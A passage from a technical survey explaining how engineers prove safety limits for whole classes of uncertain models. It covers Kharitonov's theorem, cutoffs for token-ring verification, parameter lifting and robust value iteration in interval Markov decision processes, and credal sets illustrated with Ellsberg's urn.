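Probabilistic μ-analysis is now close to industrial use. *Extension of Probabilistic Gain, Phase, Disk and Delay Margins* (Somers, Roos and colleagues) adapts it to systems with several inputs and outputs, for which the Harrier study could give margins but no probabilities. *STOchastic Worst-case Analysis Toolbox (STOWAT)* (Roos, Biannic and Torres, 2025) reports that Airbus and Thales are evaluating the software for spacecraft.

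Random simulation nevertheless remains the industry standard, according to Lötzsch, Burgin and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis of Satellite Attitude Control Using Polynomial Chaos*. They consider probabilistic μ-analysis promising but still too slow for complex industrial models unless engineers simplify them. They instead run the full model at selected parameter values, fit a polynomial to the results and then sample the polynomial, which is much quicker to evaluate. For a weather satellite with 11 uncertain parameters, this reproduced the results of random simulation almost perfectly and was 20 to 30 times faster. But a polynomial that matches the average and spread of the results may still be inaccurate in a rare worst case. A narrow peak like the one that 100,000 samples missed could also fall between the points used to fit the polynomial.

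## When checking a few models settles the claim for all

Checking corners or random samples can miss the worst case, but for some classes mathematicians have proved that if a few specific members have the property, every member does. Checking those few then proves the property for the whole class.

### Kharitonov's theorem

The behaviour of many linear systems is a sum of terms such as exp(λt), where the numbers λ are the roots of a polynomial. For the tank with the continuous controller, the polynomial is s + bk and its only root is −bk. The system settles if every root has a negative real part, and engineers then call the polynomial *stable*. A cubic polynomial

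s³ + as² + bs + c

is stable exactly when a, b and c are positive and ab is greater than c. (Here b is just a coefficient, not the valve constant.)

Suppose that a lies between 2 and 3, b between 3 and 4, and c between 1 and 5. The smallest possible ab is 6 and the largest c is 5, so every polynomial in the class is stable. If c could reach 7, some would be unstable, such as the one with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 7.

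Testing one polynomial of higher degree is still easy for a computer, but the condition for stability soon gets too complicated for this kind of argument about a whole class. In 1978 Vladimir Kharitonov proved a theorem that avoids the difficulty. If each coefficient can take any value in its own interval, whatever values the others take, then the whole class is stable exactly when four particular members are. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) calls Kharitonov's article a milestone. The four polynomials use only the ends of the intervals, in patterns that start from the constant term and repeat every four powers:

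| Pattern, from the constant term up | c | b | a | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low, high, high | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| high, low, low, high | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| high, high, low, low | 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| low, high, high, low | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The fourth entry in each pattern applies to the coefficient of s³, which is fixed at 1. In every row ab exceeds c, so the class is stable. If c can reach 7, the second polynomial fails. A polynomial of degree ten with eleven uncertain coefficients has 2¹¹ = 2,048 corners, but the theorem still requires checking only four of them.

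The proof starts by supposing that some member of the class is unstable. Changing the coefficients gradually from those of a stable member to those of the unstable one would, at some point, put a root at s = jω for a real number ω, where the real part is neither negative nor positive. The polynomial would then equal zero at jω. For the cubic,

p(jω) = (c − aω²) + j(bω − ω³).

The real part depends only on a and c, and the imaginary part only on b. More generally, the coefficients of even powers affect only the real part, and those of odd powers only the imaginary part. At each frequency, the values of the polynomials in the class therefore fill a rectangle whose corners are the values of the four Kharitonov polynomials. It remains to show that the rectangle never contains zero.

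Stefan, Welters and Elsinger (2025), in *Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop*, give a short argument for this. The value of a polynomial has a real part h and an imaginary part g. For a stable polynomial, this value turns anticlockwise around zero as ω increases, so hg′ − h′g is positive. At any point in the rectangle, h is a weighted average of the real parts on the left and right sides, and g is a weighted average of the imaginary parts on the bottom and top sides. Multiplying out shows that hg′ − h′g is then a weighted average of its values at the four corners, which are all positive, so it is positive too. The point therefore cannot be zero, because h and g would both be 0 there, making hg′ − h′g equal to 0.

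The theorem also holds if the highest coefficient can be zero. Stefan and colleagues give an example in which the coefficient of s⁴ lies between 0 and 1, so two of the four Kharitonov polynomials are cubics and the other two have degree four. All four are stable, and so is the whole class. A class like this can include models with and without some fast effect, such as a slight lag in a valve. An engineer who knows how large the effect could be doesn't have to decide whether it is there.

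### When the coefficients move together

Now take two other cubics:

s³ + 0.1s² + 0.1s + 0.009 and s³ + 10s² + 10s + 99.

Both are stable, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 is greater than 0.009, and 10 × 10 = 100 is greater than 99. Halfway between them, a and b are 5.05 and c is about 49.5. But 5.05² is only about 25.5, so the midpoint is unstable. Along the straight line from the first cubic to the second, the polynomial becomes unstable after about 0.001% of the distance and stays unstable until about 99%. Checking only the two ends would therefore miss that almost the whole class is unstable.

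This does not contradict Kharitonov's theorem, because the three coefficients here all depend on a single unknown, the distance along the line. If they could vary independently between the same limits, the class would include a = 0.1, b = 0.1 and c = 99, which is one of the four Kharitonov polynomials and is unstable.

An engineer can always ignore the connection between the coefficients and apply the theorem to the larger class in which they vary independently. If the four polynomials are stable, the original class is too, but the test is conservative because the original class may still be stable even if one of them is not. For example, every polynomial on the line from s³ + s² + s + 0.5 to s³ + 3s² + 3s + 6 is stable, but the larger class contains s³ + s² + s + 6, which is not.

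Coefficients often move together in practice, because one physical quantity, such as a mass, enters several of them. A controller has the same effect, since it multiplies the uncertain polynomials of the system by fixed polynomials of its own. The *Box Theorem*, which *Improved Results on Robust Stability of Multivariable Interval Control Systems* uses, covers sums of the form

F₁P₁ + F₂P₂ + … + FₘPₘ,

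where each F is a fixed polynomial and each P has independent coefficients in intervals. Provided that the highest power never disappears, the class is stable exactly when certain line segments are stable throughout. Each segment moves one P along an edge between two of its Kharitonov polynomials and holds every other P at one of its own four. Two uncertain polynomials give at most 32 segments.

The pair of cubics fits this form. F₁ is the first cubic, F₂ is the difference between the two, P₁ is 1, and P₂ is a number between 0 and 1. The theorem then requires testing the whole segment, which finds the instability that testing only the two ends would miss. Each segment has only one unknown, so testing all of it is much easier than testing the original class.

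No such theorem supported the corner checks on aircraft, and some of the worst cases lay inside the box. Whether checking the ends is enough also depends on the property. Stability at both ends does not guarantee stability in between. But the expected loss under a mixture of two probability distributions always lies between the expected losses under the two, so a limit that holds for both also holds for every mixture.

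### Rings of any size

Software engineers face the same problem when a program has to work with any number of identical components. A network protocol, for example, should work with three computers or three thousand. *Model checking*, an automatic method that explores every state a system can reach, can verify each size separately but can't go through all of them. In *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, Namjoshi (1998) says the usual practice is to check a few sizes, and compares this to testing, with all the same disadvantages. The practice rests on the assumption that a bug in a large system would also appear in a small one. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues explain in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* that this can be proved for some classes of systems.

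Such a theorem gives a *cutoff*, a number c such that a property holds for systems of every size if it holds for all sizes up to c. In 1995 Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found cutoffs for *token rings*, in which identical processes sit in a circle and pass a token in one direction. One example is Robin Milner's scheduler. Each process starts its task when it receives the token, and passes the token on. It starts the task again only once the task has finished and the token has returned.

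Lipparini (2019), in *Decision Techniques for Parameterized Verification*, proves the cutoffs for four kinds of property. The examples here are for Milner's scheduler:

| What the property mentions | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each process by itself | No process restarts its task before finishing it | 2 |
| Each process and the next one | A process doesn't start twice without the next one starting in between | 3 |
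| Any two processes | A process doesn't start twice without every other one starting in between | 4 |
| Each process, the next one and any third | After a process starts, no third process starts before the next one does | 5 |

These numbers depend on the form of the property, not on what the processes do, so they apply whether a process has five states or five million.

The cutoff of 4 for any two processes shows how the proof works. All the processes are alike, so only the position of the second relative to the first matters. The second can be just after the first, just before it, or separated from it on both sides. A ring of four is the smallest that contains all three arrangements, because in a ring of three every process is next to every other. If two processes are far apart in a ring of 100, the other 98 affect them only by passing the token along, and a single process on each side can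 do the same. Any sequence of events involving the two processes in the large ring can therefore also happen in the ring of four, and vice versa.

This argument assumes that every process holding the token eventually passes it on and that the token carries no information. The property also must not depend on the number of steps, because the token takes longer to travel round a larger ring. For example, "the token returns within 10 passes" is true in every ring of up to 10 processes and false in a ring of 11.

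Getting the conditions slightly wrong can make a cutoff false. An earlier paper had stated that 2k was a cutoff for rings, for a broad class of properties that mention k processes. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) gives a counterexample with k = 3, the property "there are two processes such that every process is one of them or next to one of them". In a ring of six, two processes on opposite sides and their four neighbours make up the whole ring. In a ring of seven, any two processes and their neighbours leave out at least one process. The property therefore holds for every size up to 2k = 6 and fails at seven. Aminof and colleagues prove that 2k is correct when the property makes a claim about every choice of k processes and doesn't mix "for every" with "there is".

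### Where no cutoff exists

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system and property, whether the property holds at every size.

Later proofs for rings show why passing many checks may be little evidence that a property holds for every size. They use a *two-counter machine*, a simple program that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, or test for zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it halts. One process in the ring runs the program, and the others each store one bit of each counter's total, so a ring of n processes can count up to n − 1. Suppose the program halts after counting to a million. The property "the program never halts" is then true in every ring of up to a million processes and false in a ring of a million and one. An algorithm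 that could decide the property for all sizes could also decide whether the program halts, so no such algorithm exists.

A small change to the system can rule out a cutoff. If the token is only a signal, checking rings of up to five processes is enough for all the properties in the table. Namjoshi reports that the problem becomes undecidable if the token carries even one bit of information. Aminof and colleagues show that the same happens in two-way rings if the processes can choose which direction to send the token and which direction to receive it from. These classes have no cutoff, because checking every size up to it would be an algorithm for deciding the problem.

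### Recent cutoff results

In other kinds of system, a process can make certain moves only if some other process is in a particular state. Bloem and colleagues describe a result by Emerson and Vineet Kahlon that gives a cutoff of |Q| + 2 for such systems, where |Q| is the number of states a process can be in. If each process has ten states, this means checking systems of up to 12 processes.

Adding time can invalidate a cutoff of this kind. *Parametric disjunctive timed networks* (2025) considers similar processes with clocks. If a process may stay in any state indefinitely, the number of states is a cutoff, because one process that reaches a state can wait there and keep allowing the others to move. If deadlines force it to leave, many different processes may have to occupy the state at different times, so that cutoff no longer works.

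A cutoff can also come from a program's structure rather than from identical components. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) studies programs that convert one software design into another. An automatic solver checks the program on all inputs up to a certain size. For a restricted set of programs and properties, a theorem about the programming language shows that this check is enough to prove the property for inputs of any size. The theorem relies on features such as running the program's rules in layers and limiting how much of the input each rule can match.

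Engineers can also use cutoffs to design systems. *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) describes how to search for one process that works in every system up to the cutoff, and therefore in systems of all sizes. Like the tank's controller, this process has to work throughout the class. But the search may never finish, because designing even a small distributed system is typically undecidable, according to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025).

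In all these cases, checking a few models justifies the general claim because a theorem connects them to the rest, not because of how many there are or how much they differ. The two stable cubics differ by a factor of 100 in two coefficients and 11,000 in the third, but their agreement is almost no evidence about the polynomials between them. Rings of two, three and four identical processes are very similar, yet checking them can settle a claim about every larger ring. The theorem's conditions still have to be true of the real system. If a computer crashes while holding the token, it never passes the token on, and the cutoff proof doesn't apply to that ring, whatever its size.

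## Markov models with unknown probabilities

A claim such as "harm has probability at most 30%" requires a model that includes chance. The usual choice is a *Markov chain*, a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to every other. Under the *Markov assumption*, these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. A *Markov decision process* adds a choice of actions, so the probabilities depend on both the action and the state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the actions. With a fixed policy, the decision process behaves like a Markov chain.

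A *probabilistic model checker* computes the chance of ever reaching a harmful state, but it normally needs exact transition probabilities, which people seldom have. A *parametric* model replaces the numbers with formulas such as p and 1 − p, and the same unknown p may appear in many places. An *interval* model gives each transition its own range, such as 10% to 20%. A *robust* Markov decision process allows any set of transition probabilities, though researchers usually require the set to be convex, meaning that a mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. Each of these describes an infinite class of models, and the aim is to prove a limit on the chance of harm for every member.

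### Parameter lifting

Suppose a remote controller fills the tank by sending one message to open the valve and a later one to close it. Each message arrives with probability p, independently of the other. The tank overflows if the first message arrives and the second does not, which has probability p(1 − p). Checking only p = 0 and p = 1 finds no risk, because the valve never opens at p = 0 and always closes at p = 1. The risk is highest at p = 1/2, where it reaches 25%.

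Calculus finds the maximum of a formula this short. For a larger model, software can derive the formula by eliminating states one at a time, but the formula's length may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) describes a circuit model with about 300,000 states whose formula had 4,640 terms and took about 90 seconds to compute.

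*Parameter lifting* avoids the formula. The software treats the p in each state as a separate unknown, so the risk becomes p₁(1 − p₂). It then needs to consider only the lowest and highest value of each copy, because raising one copy while the others stay fixed either never lowers the risk or never raises it. Picking the low or high value in each state is like picking an action in a Markov decision process, so ordinary software for those processes can find the worst combination.

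If p lies between a and b, the worst combination is p₁ = b and p₂ = a, which gives a bound of b(1 − a). Over the whole range from 0 to 1 this is 100%, which is useless, but cutting the range into pieces improves it:

| Equal pieces | Largest bound on any piece |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 8 | 31.25% |
| 16 | 28.1% |

Splitting the range of p into sixteen pieces therefore proves that the risk is at most 30% for every p. The software needs only eight, because it cuts only the pieces that fail. The two outer quarters already pass with a bound of 25%, and most of the cutting happens around p = 1/2. Tighter limits require narrower pieces. Proving a limit of 26% by repeated halving requires pieces as narrow as 1/64, and no number of cuts is enough to prove a limit of exactly 25%.

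With many parameters, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the connections between copies matter little. Lifting can be slow even with one parameter. For a randomized algorithm that coordinates five processes, it settled 64% of the range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of an hour, while an exact solver settled at least 99% in 15 seconds.

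*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for cutting by merging steps that use the same parameter. In the tank example, merging would replace the two messages with a single step that leads to an overflow with probability p(1 − p). That expression ranges from exactly 0 to 25%, so one check is enough. The paper's own example adds a third event of probability q, with p between 30% and 60% and q between 60% and 70%. The true maximum is 17.5%, but letting the two copies of p vary separately gives 29.4%. Proving a limit of 20% takes at least six checks with cutting and one with merging. Some models with up to 100 parameters, which ordinary lifting could not handle, took seconds to check after merging.

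Checking the ends of the ranges is enough if the risk only ever rises, or only ever falls, as each parameter increases, because the worst case then has every parameter at one end of its range. This property is hard to check in general, but Jansen and colleagues describe software that can often detect it from the structure of the model. They also report that a search for one set of parameter values with a desired property can handle tens of thousands of parameters. Such a search can refute a safety claim on models far too large for lifting, but it can't prove one.

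### Robust value iteration

The standard method for interval models and other robust decision processes is *robust value iteration*, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain in detail. Let V(s) be the worst-case probability of eventual harm from state s. The computer starts with V = 1 in the harmful states and V = 0 everywhere else, and then repeatedly updates every other state:

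V_new(s) = min over actions a of [ max over permitted P of ∑ P(s′)·V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The policy picks the action with the lowest risk, assuming the worst permitted probabilities for each action.

For intervals, the inner maximum is easy to find. Suppose the next state is an overflow with probability 5% to 10%, a high water level with probability 20% to 40%, or a normal level with probability 60% to 70%. The lower limits add up to 85%, leaving 15% to distribute. The worst case gives as much of this as possible to the most dangerous state. The overflow gets 5%, which takes it to its limit, and the high level gets the other 10%. If the risk of eventual harm is 20% from a high level and 10% from a normal one, the total is

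0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 22%.

The values start too low and rise towards the true answer, so stopping early may understate the risk. This doesn't matter when people only want a good policy, but a proof that harm has probability at most 30% needs an upper bound. Variants such as *interval iteration* provide one by approaching the answer from both sides.

### When the unknowns are connected

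Robust value iteration chooses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. The result is exact only if the class contains every combination of those choices. Researchers call this assumption *rectangularity*, because the class is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

The assumption is wrong whenever one physical cause affects many states. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, give the example of a network whose loss rate does not depend on whether a protocol is sending a test signal or useful data. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, consider a drone flying between obstacles. The wind may push the drone left into one obstacle or right into another but is unlikely to do both, yet a rectangular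 model allows the worst wind at every point. The proof is still valid, but its bound may be too pessimistic to certify anything, as with the 100% bound for the tank.

The extra combinations can be realistic. Suppose each of the two messages arrives half the time, but receiving the first drains the valve's battery, so the valve always misses the second. The tank then overflows 50% of the time, twice the maximum of p(1 − p), because the messages are no longer independent. A model with separate intervals covers this case if the second message's range includes zero. Treating the copies separately is needlessly cautious only if the engineer has good reason to think both messages have the same probability and neither affects the other.

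Rectangular models also cover some changes over time. Suilen and colleagues cite a theorem by Garud Iyengar that, for rectangular classes, the worst-case expected reward is the same whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed or change on every visit to a state. Others have proved the same for the probability of reaching a state in an interval chain. A limit proved for a constant but unknown loss rate in each state therefore still holds if that rate changes within its interval.

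A weaker assumption, *s-rectangularity*, keeps states separate but lets the actions within a state share unknowns. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, a probability x between 0.1 and 0.9 affects two actions in opposite ways. If the worst x can depend on which action the policy has taken, the guaranteed reward is 55. If x must be the same for both actions, a policy that chooses between them with a fair coin gets 75 whatever x is. The better guarantee requires a randomized policy, which ordinary Markov decision processes never need for this kind of objective.

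### Complexity and tools

How hard it is to prove a limit for the whole class depends mostly on how the unknowns are connected:

| How the unknowns enter | Difficulty of checking every member |
|---|---|
| A separate interval for each transition | Polynomial time |
| A separate convex set for each state or action | Polynomial time for a fixed policy |
| A fixed number of shared parameters in a Markov chain | Polynomial time |
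| Any number of shared parameters in a Markov chain | As hard as showing that a polynomial in many variables has no real root |
| A convex set that links different states | NP-hard, even for a fixed policy |

Much of what is known about shared parameters comes from *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019). *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that, without rectangularity or a similar condition, even approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

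A smaller class can be harder to solve. Finding the best memoryless policy for two fully known environments is NP-hard, whereas finding the best policy for an infinite rectangular class with convex sets is often tractable. The two environments link the states, because a bad probability in one state comes with a particular set of probabilities in all the others. A policy with memory could also do better by identifying which environment it is in.

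An algorithm is *strongly polynomial* if the number of arithmetic steps it takes is polynomial in the size of the model and does not depend on how many digits the model's numbers have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives such an algorithm for rectangular models in which each probability may differ from its estimate by up to a fixed amount. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extends this result to arbitrary intervals and several other kinds of uncertainty set. It also shows how to write any rectangular problem with linear constraints as a single linear program. Zhong and Ye note that a strongly polynomial algorithm for all such problems would also give one for linear programming in general.

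These results assume a fixed discount, where each step counts for a set percentage less than the one before. A limit on the chance that harm ever occurs has no discount. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking such a limit still takes polynomial time for interval decision processes. The paper extends the problem to groups of agents with limited memory that see only part of the state, for which the best known methods need much more computation.

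The model checkers PRISM and Storm both support interval decision processes, though in 2024 Suilen and colleagues still considered general-purpose tools for robust models fairly limited. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) includes interval models in a hands-on tutorial. The methods are also spreading to systems with random times between events. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) reports a definite answer for every benchmark in its tests of single parameter regions, usually within a second.

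### Learning intervals from data

Intervals can come from repeated observation. If an action leads to a certain next state in 100 out of 1,000 tries, the natural estimate is 10%, and a statistical formula puts a range around it. To get a stated confidence for a whole model, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, divide the permitted chance of error equally among the unknown transitions. The chance that at least one interval misses its true probability is then no greater than the permitted total.

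Suppose a model has 100 unknown transitions, and an engineer wants 99.99% confidence that every interval is right. Each interval can then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If the tank's link has lost 100 of 1,000 messages, Hoeffding's inequality, the traditional choice, gives a loss rate between 1.5% and 18.5%. The Wilson interval, which Schnitzer and colleagues use, is narrower, from 6.2% to 15.7%. With 10,000 losses in 100,000 messages, the Wilson interval would be 9.5% to 10.5%.

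After 1,000 messages, p is therefore between 84.3% and 93.8%. Treating the two messages separately gives an upper bound of 14.7% on the risk of an overflow, and using one shared p lowers this bound to 13.2%. Sharing p makes much less difference here than when p could be anything from 0 to 1. It can also narrow the intervals, because an engineer who knows that two transitions have the same probability can pool their data.

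The 99.99% figure helps bound α, the chance that the real system lies outside the class, but it only accounts for sampling error. The formula treats every try from the same state as independent, which relies on the Markov assumption. If all 1,000 messages were sent on one calm afternoon, they may be poor evidence of how the link behaves in a storm, and the interval will be much too narrow.

### Environments drawn at random

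Parameters such as wind speed vary from day to day, and a policy designed for the worst storm on record may be needlessly cautious on other days. If historical data or new trials provide a random sample of environments, engineers can instead limit how often a policy will fall short. The sampling bound from flight control clearance applies here, with each environment counted as one sample.

Badings and colleagues use it to estimate on what fraction of days a drone could complete its mission. One of their drone models has 900 random parameters, which again doesn't increase the number of samples they need. But they assume the operator sees the weather first and picks a policy to suit it, so their guarantee is weaker than one for a single policy that works in nearly all weather. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) gives proofs for entire regions of parameter values, with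 no sampling error, but also lets the policy depend on the parameters.

Rickard and colleagues look for a single policy that can be used without knowing the parameters, but their method requires exact models of the sampled environments. Schnitzer and colleagues look for the same kind of policy without requiring exact models. For most of their test problems, they drew 600 environments, learned a policy from half of them and checked it on the rest. They built an interval model of each environment from up to a million observed runs. Because the environments used for checking played no part in choosing the policy, the guarantee holds however the policy was learned, including by reinforcement learning.

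One test problem is a drone model with 4,096 states, 86,912 transitions and 15 parameters. The interval models guaranteed at least a 71.0% chance of reaching the target without a crash in every environment used for checking. The true figure for the worst of these environments was 71.1%, so learning the probabilities from data barely lowered the guarantee. With 99% confidence, the chance that the policy would fall below 71.0% in a new environment was at most 2.7%. It fell below that level in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments. If the researchers had known the 300 environments exactly, the ordinary sampling formula would have given a limit of about 1.5%. About half of the gap between 2.7% and 0.3% therefore comes from the limited number of environments, and the rest from allowing for errors in the learned intervals. The largest model tested, of a network protocol, had 80,980 states.

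Users can also ignore a few of the worst environments to get a better performance guarantee at a higher risk. For the drone, leaving out the worst five raises the risk limit to 5.2%, and leaving out ten raises it to 7.5%. None of these limits would hold if the climate changed or a customer flew the drone somewhere else.

### The states, the possible transitions and the Markov assumption

The list of states stays the same however wide the intervals are. If the tank's model has no state for a leaking pipe, no choice of probabilities adds one. Intervals can, however, compensate for merging states. Control researchers often divide a continuous system into a finite number of regions and make the intervals wide enough to cover the differences between points in the same region. Under suitable conditions, a guarantee for the interval model then also holds for the original system, but it covers only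 the variables that someone included in that system.

Most methods also fix which transitions are possible, so an unknown probability can be tiny, but it can't be zero in some members of the class and positive in others. Suppose the controller keeps resending a message until the valve confirms it. If the probability p that each attempt succeeds is positive, however small, the message eventually gets through with probability 1, but if p = 0, it never does. An engineer can therefore prove that the valve will eventually close if the range for p is "above 0 and up to 1%", but not if the range includes 0. Data alone can't justify leaving out zero for a transition that nobody has seen, so Schnitzer and colleagues assume that the engineer already knows which transitions can occur.

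Newer methods relax this. Heck and colleagues can verify parameter ranges in which some transitions disappear. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, do the same for intervals that include zero and for complex requirements on the order of events. They found that verification then becomes more like solving a game and needs a special kind of automaton to track the requirement. The modeller still has to list each transition that might occur, because a transition left out of the model has probability zero in every member of the class.

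The Markov assumption is the hardest of the three to check, because it concerns everything the states leave out. In the draining battery example, the chance that a message arrives depends on whether the previous one did. An engineer can repair the model by adding the battery's charge to the state, but ten levels of charge would multiply the number of states by ten. An interval model can cover the battery without these extra states if its intervals include the probabilities for both a full battery and an empty one. Intervals learned by counting messages would not include both, because they would settle around the average of the two.

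## Sets of probability distributions

An interval gives the range of one unknown probability but not its connection to others. Suppose an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue can be from 0 to 2/3, and so can the probability of drawing yellow, but the two must add up to 2/3. A set of probability distributions can record both the ranges and the sum. Every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, and each divides the remaining 2/3 differently between blue and yellow.

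A *credal set*, the philosopher Isaac Levi's term, is a set of distributions that is closed and convex. Closed means that it includes its own boundary, and convex means that it includes every mixture of its members. The statistician Peter Walley developed much of the theory in a 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. For a quantity f, such as a payoff or a loss, and a credal set C,

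lower expectation of f = min over p in C of ∑ p(x)·f(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The *upper expectation* is the corresponding maximum. An event's probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the same definitions give lower and upper probabilities. The claim "harm has probability at most 1%" holds for the whole set exactly when the upper probability of harm is at most 1%. If there are finitely many outcomes, a computer can find these values by linear programming. Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, adds that the lower expectations of all quantities together determine the credal set, so they lose no information about it.

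### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg used an urn like this in 1961 to challenge the idea that people choose as if they had one probability for every event. Each of these bets pays $1 if it wins:

| Bet wins on | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single distribution can justify both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b, and the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

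In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed choosing the option with the highest lower expectation, a rule that does justify both. Levi's rule is more permissive. It first allows any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set, then applies further conditions that depend on the person's values. The first step allows a bet on either red or blue, since blue is the better bet if the urn has more than 30 blue balls.

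People's choices are weak evidence about how they ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports experiments in which Ellsberg's pattern was rarer than expected, and a proposal that people simply distrust whoever is offering the bet. A better argument for credal sets compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin that nobody has tossed. Someone using a single probability would likely assign 1/2 to heads for both. A credal set can give exactly 1/2 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single probabilities reply that they can still distinguish the coins, because one more toss should change the probability much more for the untested coin. This is true, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin now.

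Credal sets can also arise when every measured probability is precise. Suppose that two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and nobody knows how their failures are related. For any two events A and B,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)),

so the probability that both safeguards fail is between 0 and 1%. The usual figure of 0.01% assumes that they fail independently, which the measurements don't establish.

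### The worst case and the average

Suppose three models give harm probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 9%, and an analyst gives them weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. The average is

0.45 × 0.1% + 0.45 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 9% = 0.99%,

which passes a limit of 1%. The worst case is 9%, which fails it.

If good evidence supports the weights, the probability of harm is 0.99%, and the worst case of 9% greatly exaggerates it. If the weights are guesses, the pass is weak evidence that the probability is below the limit, because the average reaches the limit when the third model's weight rises from 10% to about 10.1%. At 11%, the average is 1.08%. The worst case ignores the weights, so a model that almost nobody believes can decide the result. A credal set can also represent partial knowledge of the weights. If the third model's weight is between 5% and 20%, the probability of harm is between about 0.5% and 1.9%.

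Keeping only the average can also hide a connection between events. Suppose the system runs at two sites, and each model treats harm at one site as independent of harm at the other. The weighted probability of harm at both is 0.45 × (0.1%)² + 0.45 × (0.1%)² + 0.10 × (9%)², or about 0.081%. Squaring the average gives 0.0098%, which is too low by a factor of eight. Averaging the models makes the two events dependent, because harm at one site makes the third model more likely to be right. Eckhardt and Lee's separately written programs fail together for the same mathematical reason.

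### Why checking a few models covers their mixtures

A *mixture* of the three models picks one of them at random, with some weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and then behaves like that model. The expected value of f under the mixture is

w₁E₁(f) + w₂E₂(f) + w₃E₃(f),

where E₁(f) is its expected value under the first model, and so on. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest of the three numbers or smaller than the smallest. The worst case over all the mixtures is therefore reached at one of the original models, and checking three models proves a limit for infinitely many.

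The same reasoning applies to any credal set over finitely many outcomes, because such a set consists of all the mixtures of its *extreme points*, the members that are not mixtures of others. The urn's set has two extreme points, one with no blue balls and one with no yellow balls. Pedersen and Wheeler prove in *Demystifying Dilation* that the extreme points also give the worst case for conditional probabilities, provided the condition has positive probability under every member. Conditioning a mixture changes its weights, but the result is still a weighted average of the conditioned extreme points.

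The property has to be an expected value or a conditional probability. Variance, for example, can be higher for a mixture than for any of its parts. If one model gives a payoff of exactly 0 and another gives exactly 1, each has zero variance, but an equal mixture of the two has a variance of 1/4.

A mixture of two models is also different from a model with an intermediate parameter. For the tank whose valve needs one message to open and another to close, the risk of overflow was zero at p = 0 and p = 1 but 25% at p = 1/2. In an equal mixture of the models with p = 0 and p = 1, either both messages arrive or neither does, so the tank never overflows. The model with p = 1/2 is not a mixture of those two models, so checking them does not prove anything about it.

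Mixtures also don't add any mechanism that all the original models lack, such as a leaking pipe. The class is infinite, but the claim that it contains the real system is still a strong assumption. This assumption is easiest to defend when the system switches at random between a few well-understood conditions, such as calm and stormy weather.

### Learning from evidence

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, discarding any that gave the evidence a probability of zero. This can leave a wide set just as wide, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*.

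Suppose the system with the three models runs 100 times without harm, and the runs are independent under each model. This result has a probability of 0.91¹⁰⁰, or about 0.008%, under the third model, compared with 90% under each of the other two. With the analyst's original weights, the third model's weight falls from 10% to about 0.001%, and the average risk falls to 0.1%. But a credal set that contains every mixture includes the one with 100% of the weight on the third model. Bayes' rule never lowers a weight of 100%, so the worst-case risk stays at 9% after any number of harmless runs.

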